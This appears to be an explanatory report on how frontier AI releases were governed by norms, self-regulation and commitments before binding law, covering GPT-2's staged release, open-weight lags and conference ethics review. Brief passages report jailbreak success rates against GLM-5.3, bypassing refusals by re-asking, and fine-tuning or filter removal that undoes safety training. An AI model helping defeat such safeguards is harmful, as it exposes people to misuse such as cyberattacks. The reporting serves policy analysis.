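# How private norms and self-regulation governed the release of frontier AI before binding rules

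## Who decided on releases, and the forms a release can take

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. For most of the period from 2019 to 2026, these companies decided for themselves which models to release, to whom and with what safeguards. Informal pressures shaped those decisions: other researchers' expectations, the companies' own public promises and written policies, and commercial demand. Laws written for such models came late, in China in 2023, in the European Union in 2025 and in California in 2026.

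### What a developer decides

A general-purpose model can translate a letter, repair a computer program and answer a medical question without separate training for each. Training uses a vast number of arithmetic operations on text, images and code to produce the model's weights, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model.

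The most advanced models of 2019 are weak by today's standards, so the frontier has no fixed level of ability. Lawmakers wanted a fixed threshold and used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for ability, though it does not measure what a model can do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) towards the total. The statute is reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to be among the most advanced, though its provider can contest this and the Commission can also designate smaller models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be above the EU's threshold but below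 California's. California's Department of Technology must advise by January 2027, and every year after that, on whether the state's definition still fits.

Once a model is finished, its developer decides whether anyone outside the company may use it. If so, the developer also chooses who may use it (the whole public, paying customers or a list of approved laboratories), what form the release takes (a chat window, a connection for other people's software or a file to download) and which safeguards to apply. The form determines much of the rest. Developers can cap requests or ban abusive accounts only while the model runs on machines they control. If the model is downloaded, users can remove a content filter supplied with it.

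Choosing how to release a model involves conflicting aims, which Solaiman (2023) set out early in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Open release spreads power beyond a few rich companies and lets outsiders audit a model, while closed release makes misuse easier to control. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts models for download, so she was not neutral, but she did not argue that everything should be open. She objected that no standards body existed to define responsible release, which left that judgement largely to the organisations that built the systems.

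Three years later, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reviewed open models and their regulation in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, and still found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes the laboratories' voluntary commitments as the governance mechanism in operation for the most capable systems. Rost offers this claim as a reason for studying the commitments and does not measure it. The description also fits 2024 better than spring 2026, when duties in the EU and California had already begun.

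### Norms, self-regulation, commitments and binding rules

People often lump the informal arrangements together as "voluntary", which hides differences in who writes a rule and who can punish a breach.

A private norm is an expectation about conduct that companies or researchers follow without legal compulsion. One example is the model card, a short document that describes what a model is for and where it fails. Solaiman observed that many companies included some such documentation with their releases, although nobody enforced it. Developers did not have to sign a commitment to provide a card, but those who left it out risked some criticism from colleagues.

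Self-regulation means rules that a company or industry writes, applies to itself and can change. The main example in AI is the safety framework, a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it says it will apply. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires and no regulator directly enforces. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul; CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, counts 20 signatories. A company that breaks such a promise is not fined for doing so, but it may damage its reputation or lose customers or the goodwill of governments.

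The state imposes the penalty for breaking a binding rule. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and it can face civil penalties for violations.

Rules on the same subject can be self-regulation, a promise or law. Safety frameworks began as self-regulation, the Seoul signatories then promised to have them, and California finally required them. In the statute, California's legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

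### Six levels of access

Solaiman distinguishes six degrees of openness, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022. Besides a model's weights, developers can share training data and test results, which help outsiders judge its risks, and training code and settings, which help them rebuild it.

At the fully closed end, nobody outside the organisation can use the system, and sometimes nobody outside knows it exists. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher were fully closed even though both companies had announced them. The developer keeps full control, and outsiders can inspect only the samples it chooses to show. For example, a company might publish only generated pictures of animals and human silhouettes, which would not show how the system depicts people.

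In a gradual or staged release, a system moves through other release levels over time. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months. Between stages, the developer can look for abuse, commission research and hold back the next stage, but it cannot recall weights it has already released. Outsiders can inspect whatever the current stage offers. There is no standard interval between stages. Solaiman estimates that serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

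With hosted access, the model runs on the developer's servers and people reach it through a simple interface, as with ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. The developer can log requests, filter inputs and outputs, close accounts or switch off the whole service. Meta, for example, withdrew the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after users pointed out risks such as disinformation. Outsiders can type prompts and study the replies. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Release*, a follow-up to the first paper, that a chat window can conceal filters between the user and the model, and that the developer can swap the underlying model without notice, so a researcher who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different model.

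An application programming interface, or API, lets other people's software send requests to the model. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 this way. The developer can still identify customers, watch for risky patterns of use, limit the rate of requests and block anyone at any time. Outsiders can learn much more than through a chat window because they can run large batches of structured tests. For example, researchers used a testing tool from EleutherAI, an open-source research collective, to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models on offer, which OpenAI had not published. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. This can override its safety training, even by accident, although the weights stay on the developer's servers.

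Most people now call downloadable access "open weights". The developer publishes the weights but withholds other components, typically the training data. Researchers can then examine the model's internals, which some work requires, such as interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs. But anyone with suitable hardware can also run the model without the developer's knowledge, retrain it and disable its filters. Hosting sites can remove the file, which slows its spread but does not affect existing copies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" where open-weight models have dangerous capabilities.

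A fully open release adds the data, code and documentation. EleutherAI released its GPT-J model and the dataset behind it this way, and BigScience, a community of more than 1,000 researchers, did the same with its multilingual model BLOOM. Outsiders can examine how such a model was built as well as what it does, but the developer can revoke almost nothing afterwards. BLOOM's licence forbids certain uses, but enforcing it requires someone to discover a breach and pay to pursue it.

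At each of these levels, whether hosted, API or downloadable, a developer can open access to everyone or gate it by admitting only selected users.

### The drift towards closed release

Solaiman plotted prominent systems by date and original level of access, and most of those from before GPT-2 were near the open end. After GPT-2's staged release, closed and limited access became more common, and after 2021 the number of new systems, including closed ones, rose sharply. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally released openly, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended not to be. Google and DeepMind produced more of the closed systems than anyone else, while OpenAI more often restricted access than refused it. Most systems at the open end came from small organisations founded on openness.

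The charts do not show what caused the drift. Developers may have withheld larger models because they judged them riskier. But by then, most developers that could afford to build such models were large companies, which had competitive reasons for secrecy whatever the risk. The charts are consistent with both explanations. The sample is also not exhaustive. It leaves out fine-tuned versions and classifies each system by its first form of release, so GPT-2 stays under "staged" although anyone can download it today.

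Strong open models remained available despite the drift. In August 2026 Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported AISI's estimate that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. AISI treats the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. If that is right, a company that keeps its weights secret only delays the spread of a capability by some months. The gap may differ for other capabilities.

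### Why access is more than release

People can't use a released model if they can't run it. Solaiman and colleagues therefore separate release, which makes a component available, from access, which depends on three further things. Resourcing covers hardware and money. Technical usability covers interfaces, tools and the skill a user needs. Utility is whether the model does what a given group wants, for instance in the group's own language.

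Their figures from early 2025 show that an open-weight model can be less accessible to a school or a small charity than a closed one. Running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. At about $25,000 each, these cost $200,000 before servers and electricity. At the original precision and with the longest permitted input, the model took twelve processors, which cost about $300,000. DeepSeek's v3, also open-weight, needed about $256,000 worth of processors. GPT-4's weights were secret, but customers could use it through an API without special hardware, for $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $30 per million of output.

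The contrast is less sharp for small models and for hosted ones. Small models that imitate a large one can run on a single processor, and some of them on a personal computer. Other companies host Llama and sell access to it by the token, at $5 per million tokens of input in the same comparison. The host can log and block users without Meta's involvement. Even after an open release, then, a company that did not build the model can monitor the users who rent access to it.

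How people access a model also affects its risk. A good interface lets people with little technical skill do harm as well as good, so a popular chatbot may expose a model to far more people who would misuse it than a model file that few can run. The chatbot's owner can intervene if it can keep up with the traffic, but nobody can intervene when a copy runs on a private machine.

### Three cases that test the definition

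A release makes a model, or the use of it, available to people outside the developer. Three cases show where the edges lie.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment is not a release, but it can matter a great deal. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and may let these models read private code or launch training runs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code. An internal model does not generate the complaints, press coverage and independent research that a released one does, so the public learns only what the company discloses.

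The law draws the line slightly differently. In SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, though large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal use. The Act's obligations apply when a provider places a model on the market, and Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reads this exemption as excluding models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most advanced tier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion because the Act also covers "putting into service", which includes supply for a provider's own use.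 On either reading, a company could have legal duties in Europe for a model it has never released.

California's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. This exception is worth borrowing because without it, giving a model to a laboratory for safety testing would count as a release.

The second case is a download gated by application, in which a company gives the weights to researchers who apply and prove who they are. This is a release, since outsiders hold the model, and it belongs with open weights because the application process only determines who gets the first copies. In a restricted release, selected users have access under terms the developer can enforce or withdraw. Here the company can enforce very little. It can reject an applicant, but it cannot reliably tell whether an approved one has shared a login or passed the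 file to a friend. Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloadable systems but grants that it still creates some barrier.

The third form is a chatbot whose weights stay secret. It meets the definition of a release because the public can use it, and it may be available to hundreds of millions of people. California law also counts making a model available to a third party for use as a release, and the European Commission counts availability through APIs, cloud services or applications just as it counts downloads. Journalists call such a model "closed", which describes the weights but can suggest that the developer has held the model back.

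### When binding duties began

Ordinary privacy, copyright and fraud law always applied to AI companies, but the relevant dates here are those of rules written for generative, general-purpose or frontier AI.

| Date | Place | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2023 | China | Interim Measures on generative AI services |
| 1 August 2024 | EU | AI Act in force, without duties yet for general-purpose models |
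| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2026 | California | SB 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models, including fines |
| 1 January 2027 | New York | RAISE Act |
| 2 August 2027 | EU | Compliance deadline for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |

China was the first to introduce binding rules. Guarini Global's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* describes the measures as the country's first binding regulation on generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued them five weeks before they took effect.

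According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and its FAQ, providers of general-purpose models have had legal duties in the EU since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for breaches during the first year. Officials held compliance talks with the companies instead. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and make it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a binding rule is one whose breach carries a penalty, the EU's rules for these models became binding on that day.

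In the United States, states rather than Congress passed laws on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. Sources give two signing dates for New York's RAISE Act because Governor Kathy Hochul signed it twice. She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), and an amended, final version on 27 March 2026. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). By June 2026, according to CSIS, Illinois had approved a similar law, SB 315, while the federal government had set up only a voluntary scheme under which companies may give it access to models before release.

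The period before binding rules therefore ends on a different date in each place. A company that released a new frontier model worldwide in November 2025 was subject to binding rules in China if it offered the service there. In the EU it had duties but faced no fine, and in California SB 53 had been signed but was not yet in effect.

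## Withholding a model and releasing it in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent English, but declined to publish the full version. This was unusual in machine learning. According to *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, early leaders of the field had deliberately created a norm of openness so that others could evaluate each advance and the whole field could move forward. OpenAI spent the next nine months releasing GPT-2 in stages and publishing what it learned, which makes it possible to check what the delay achieved.

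### How OpenAI released GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI released only a small version of the model, with code for generating text from it, and withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. It called this decision an experiment and was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

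In its February announcement, OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but didn't plan a staged release. As MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI revised its stance in May and began to publish successively larger versions. A model's size is its number of parameters, also called weights.

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
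| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of output from all four sizes, a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Model-sharing agreement, technical report |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Better detector, model card |

(OpenAI's early announcements gave the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. They are the same models.)

In May OpenAI named the factors behind its decision, including how easily each model size produced coherent text, how soon others would replicate it, known misuse and the demand for good uses. It judged that many others could already train something like the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI gave no cut-offs for these factors, so an outsider could not have used them to predict the next release.

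Four research organisations received the full GPT-2 model before the public did. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether the model's output could still be detected after fine-tuning. OpenAI drew up a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing models between organisations and published it for others to reuse. OpenAI found it harder to talk with other laboratories, because this meant speaking candidly about proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to approach.

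### What the research found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell showed people news articles, some by GPT-2 and some from the *New York Times*. In one cohort, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for the real ones. A person had picked some of the better GPT-2 samples, to imitate a disinformation campaign with a human editor, so the 72% does not describe the model's raw output. In a later Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2 on a scale out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model.

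The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and used it to generate propaganda for each ideology. This showed that an extremist group could do the same, but it is not evidence that any group had.

In August OpenAI put the accuracy of automatic detectors of machine-written text in the low to mid 90s per cent, well short of the 99.9% or more it thought a usable system would need. By November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. To see why the gap matters, suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 that people wrote, so about five in six of its alarms would be false. With 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

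OpenAI also watched for misuse of GPT-2. In November it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, though it had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

### The argument for withholding

A decision to withhold a model rests on four premises:

1. Releasing the model would enable serious harm.
2. If the developer withholds it, people who would misuse it cannot soon get an equivalent.
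3. Somebody uses the delay to prepare.
4. The benefits lost by waiting are smaller than the harm avoided.

Withholding a model is worthwhile if *t*(*sh* − *b*) + *P* is greater than zero. Here *t* is the number of months the model is withheld, *h* is the harm it would do in a month if released, *s* is the share of that harm that withholding prevents, and *b* is the benefit lost each month. *P* is the later harm avoided through preparations that would not have happened without the delay. Once an equivalent model is freely available, *s* falls towards zero, and each further month of withholding loses *b* and gains almost nothing unless useful preparation is still going on.

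People disagreed most about how much harm GPT-2 could do. The February announcement listed possible misuses without estimating how likely or how serious they were. EFF, an American digital-rights group, objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction from language researchers, some of whom thought the model was nothing special. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* took the other side. It rejected the comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

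The later research supports only part of OpenAI's worry. GPT-2 could write text that many readers believed, at least when a human chose the samples. But propagandists could already write believable text. The danger was that GPT-2 would let them produce it cheaply and in bulk. OpenAI's partners studied persuasion, extremism, bias and detection, but did not measure how much more disinformation people would produce if it became cheaper to write.

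The delay produced some preparation: the detectors, the partners' studies and a large public set of sample outputs. It is less clear that this required withholding the model from the public. OpenAI said it published the full weights in November partly to make detection easier, which implies that outsiders could have worked on detection sooner if they had had the weights. The same release included OpenAI's detector, which helps people who want to evade it.

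CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recorded complaints that withholding GPT-2 made OpenAI's results harder to replicate and verify. Programmers still built things with the smaller versions, including a tool that completes lines of code. Waiting nine months for the largest version probably did them little harm, though the harm would be greater with a model that people depended on for their work.

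### Two student replications

By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Two replications became well known because their developers made opposite decisions about publishing them.

Connor Leahy, a student, announced in June 2019 that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 and would release it on 1 July. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an online post that collects his statements, reports that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the work. Google supplied the computing power for training, which was the expensive part, through a free programme for researchers that, by Leahy's account, did not require formal qualifications.

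Leahy invited people to change his mind. He talked with OpenAI staff for an hour and was still inclined to publish. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit. His reason was mainly about future models rather than GPT-2. He now thought that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers needed to be used to respecting one another's safety concerns and to waiting without being punished for it.

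Leahy's copy turned out to be poor. In an *Addendum* he compared its perplexity with GPT-2's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On three standard tests GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and the copy scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He still withheld it, partly because releasing it might save someone else computing time and partly because doing so would undercut his message. His restraint therefore did almost nothing to prevent misuse. It mattered more as a precedent, although restraint is easier when the model is weak.

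In August 2019 Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published a working copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* reported results similar to the original's on most of its tests. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling built the copy by adapting the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Google again provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices. The team argued that if two students could do this, many others could too, and that defenders needed large models because these were the best available tool for spotting machine-written text.

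The delay therefore kept a full-size equivalent from the public for about six months. OpenAI withheld the original for nearly three months more, and by then other developers had also released larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. That is a reasonable purpose, but the final stage can have done very little to protect the public.

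### Why little misuse settles little

OpenAI saw little misuse of GPT-2. People who approved of its caution can credit the decision to withhold the best version while researchers studied the smaller ones, and critics can reply that the model was never dangerous. Both explanations predict this result about equally well, so it does little to favour either. Misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since detectors with 95% accuracy would miss some of it and OpenAI could not see what people did privately with weights they had downloaded.

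Releasing a model in stages allows a better test of its dangers than withholding it outright. If GPT-2 had been dangerous, misuse should have grown as the larger versions came out. The 774-million-parameter version was public for almost three months, readers found its text nearly as credible as the full model's, and no misuse of it came to light. This is some evidence that releasing the full model was safe. But three months is a short time for a criminal or a government to adopt a new tool, so it is weak evidence about misuse that takes longer to develop.

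Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, has since compared withholding GPT-2 to trading on financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his essay and notes that training a GPT-2-class model from scratch by then cost around $20, down from the Brown team's $50,000. If Clark is right, the critics were right about GPT-2, but withholding a more capable model may still be worthwhile.

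### When weights leak or a rival publishes

Replicating a model takes money and skill, and the result may be worse than the original, as Leahy's was, whereas a leak gives everyone the exact model for free.

Stability AI, a London company, shared the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion with researchers in August 2022, and a copy appeared on the message board 4chan before the public release that month. The company had already planned to publish the weights, so the leak only made them available slightly early. A leak had a greater effect on Meta's plans for its language model LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the model to researchers who applied for access, intending to decide case by case who could have it. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, and Meta could no longer control who got them.

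The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with four recipients and over 99% with 500. OpenAI's legal agreement with four institutions was far safer than a broad application scheme, but it let few researchers take part.

Good security does not stop a rival from building a similar model and publishing it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Five months later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also had strong abilities of this kind. They work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in portraying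 a rival's open model as dangerous. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks.

During the five months, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This is much stronger evidence of useful preparation than anything from the GPT-2 case, though finding a flaw protects nobody until the repair reaches users. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A delay long enough to find flaws but too short to distribute the updates may leave many people exposed.

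### How long the lead lasts

Withholding a model gains time only until someone releases an equivalent with open weights, so a developer can roughly estimate that time from the usual lag between closed and open models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows each day until the next strong open model comes out. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights became public in early November.

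Open models lag further behind closed ones on cyber abilities. Lee and Barry (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis. Britain's AI Security Institute, whose estimate of four to seven months appeared earlier, had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

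| Source | Date of estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best US open model | 177 days |

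The estimates come from different tests, and the choice of test can change the measured gap, so the table does not show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public questions, or train on them by accident. If so, the public tests make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

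All of these comparisons also measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes available. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This matters for a company deciding whether to withhold a model. If it gives defenders access four months before the public, and a rival publishes an equivalent model on the day of the public release, the defenders have had four months to prepare even though the measured lag is zero.

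### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights think the spread of these models is mostly good. AISI worries about them but lists several benefits. Users can run an open-weight model privately without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own tasks and pay only for computing. The developer cannot change or withdraw a model they have come to depend on. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires the weights. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. One long run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but an estimated $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

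Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds examples of tools that no large company was likely to provide, such as speech models for the Māori language and an app that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves on a phone without a signal. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open software, and its examples are small or specialised models that make a better case for open AI in general than for publishing the weights of the world's most capable model.

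On safety, supporters usually reply that a release should be judged by its added risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing models, search engines and ordinary skill. This is a fair standard, and under it, withholding the full GPT-2 would have been hard to justify after August 2019, when the 774-million-parameter model and the Brown copy were both public. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's restrictions in June, arguing that freely available models had caught up.

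But the answer depends heavily on what one counts as already available. An attacker who can use a strong closed model only with its safeguards in place can't use its full ability. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past those on Anthropic's own models. AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. An open-weight release can therefore add a good deal of risk even when a more capable closed model is already on sale.

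Risk can also build up through releases that each look harmless, if every developer compares its new model with the latest public one. The full GPT-2, for example, gained only 0.19 points of credibility over the version before it, but 0.84 over the version before that. A developer that was too cautious can still publish the weights later, but one that released them too soon cannot recall them.

By autumn 2026 some supporters of openness were less sure. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that some called "Black October". He wrote that AI's cyber risks had started to materialise, but he took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that people were working hard on repairs. It is unclear from the disclosures alone how much open-weight models contributed, since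 closed models can find flaws too.

### What became of the publication norms

OpenAI had hoped that its handling of GPT-2 would lead the field to adopt shared rules on publication, and for some months other developers followed its example. The makers of Grover withheld their largest versions. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that Grover's makers and OpenAI had already released models at least as large. CSET found that people in AI policy largely welcomed OpenAI's effort, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky, while many machine-learning researchers saw it as a bid for attention. CSET concluded that the field had not agreed on firm norms in 2019.

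The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, took on the job of writing them. It co-hosted a dinner on the subject with OpenAI in spring 2019 and soon afterwards began a joint project. According to OpenAI, the project aimed to develop questions for scientists to ask before publishing and possible frameworks for deciding.

In 2021 the Partnership published six recommendations, which included that researchers disclose the possible harms of their work, that research leaders consider those harms earlier in a project, and that conferences and journals consider them in peer review. In 2023 it published guidance on deploying large general-purpose models, which varied by a model's capability and type of release. The Partnership had no power to make companies follow either document. Of the groups addressed in the 2021 recommendations,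 only conferences and journals could already reject a paper. OpenAI did not repeat GPT-2's staged release with GPT-3, whose weights it never published.

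## What academic review could and could not stop

Conferences were already rejecting papers on ethical grounds when the Partnership on AI published its recommendations. NeurIPS, one of the world's largest AI conferences, turned down four in 2020. How much the power to reject papers mattered for frontier models depends on what a refusal could block, which differs between four procedures that are all called review.

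### Four kinds of review

In peer review, other researchers judge whether a finished paper is sound and new enough to publish. In a conference's ethics review, specialists comment on papers that technical reviewers have flagged. A university reviews a project before it starts, usually through an institutional review board (IRB), which protects study participants. A company may also require its researchers to have papers cleared before submitting them.

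| | Who decides | When | What a refusal blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Conference chairs or journal editors, advised by reviewers | After the research | Publication there |
| Conference ethics review | Programme chairs, advised by ethics reviewers | After the research | Publication there |
| University review | A board or panel at the university | Before the research | The study or its funding |
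| Company clearance | The company's managers | Before submission | Publication by its staff |

None of these refusals blocks a product. OpenAI put its GPT-3 paper online in May 2020 and began offering the model to selected customers in June. NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, met in December. If it had rejected the paper, the researchers would have lost some prestige, but customers would have kept using GPT-3.

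Institutional review boards (IRBs) can stop a study before it begins, but under US rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying its findings. As Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR*, many boards therefore decline to review AI research that does not directly involve human subjects. For example, a board may protect volunteers who test a chatbot without considering the people the finished chatbot might mislead.

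### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The mean length was 169 words, and the shortest statements read "Not applicable". About 10% of papers opted out with this or similar wording, which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

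The GPT-3 paper had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. OpenAI took the exercise more seriously than most authors did, but it had already decided to offer the model to customers when it described the risks.

Authors had little reason to dwell on harm, and the rules were confusing. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the conference's FAQ ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while its call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. The two rules were compatible if reviewers judged the statement and the research separately, but authors had to work that out for themselves. Some of the 300 statements the researchers read listed only benefits.

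NeurIPS ran an ethics review alongside the impact statements. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the chairs sent ethics advisers 13 flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. NeurIPS rejected four on ethical grounds, roughly one for every 475 papers it accepted, and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic datasets.

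The NeurIPS 2021 programme chairs replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it, and the chairs wanted them to think about these questions while writing. The chairs therefore put the checklist in the paper template, and included questions on reproducibility and limitations as well as harm to society. Authors could answer "no" without risking rejection for it. They could discuss harms anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine.

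### Could ethics reviewers agree?

NeurIPS expanded its ethics review in 2021. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues) reports that technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference accepted eight papers on ethical conditions, all of which were met, and rejected one from its main programme because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. The organisers wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive", so the low number of rejections doesn't mean that it failed by their standards.

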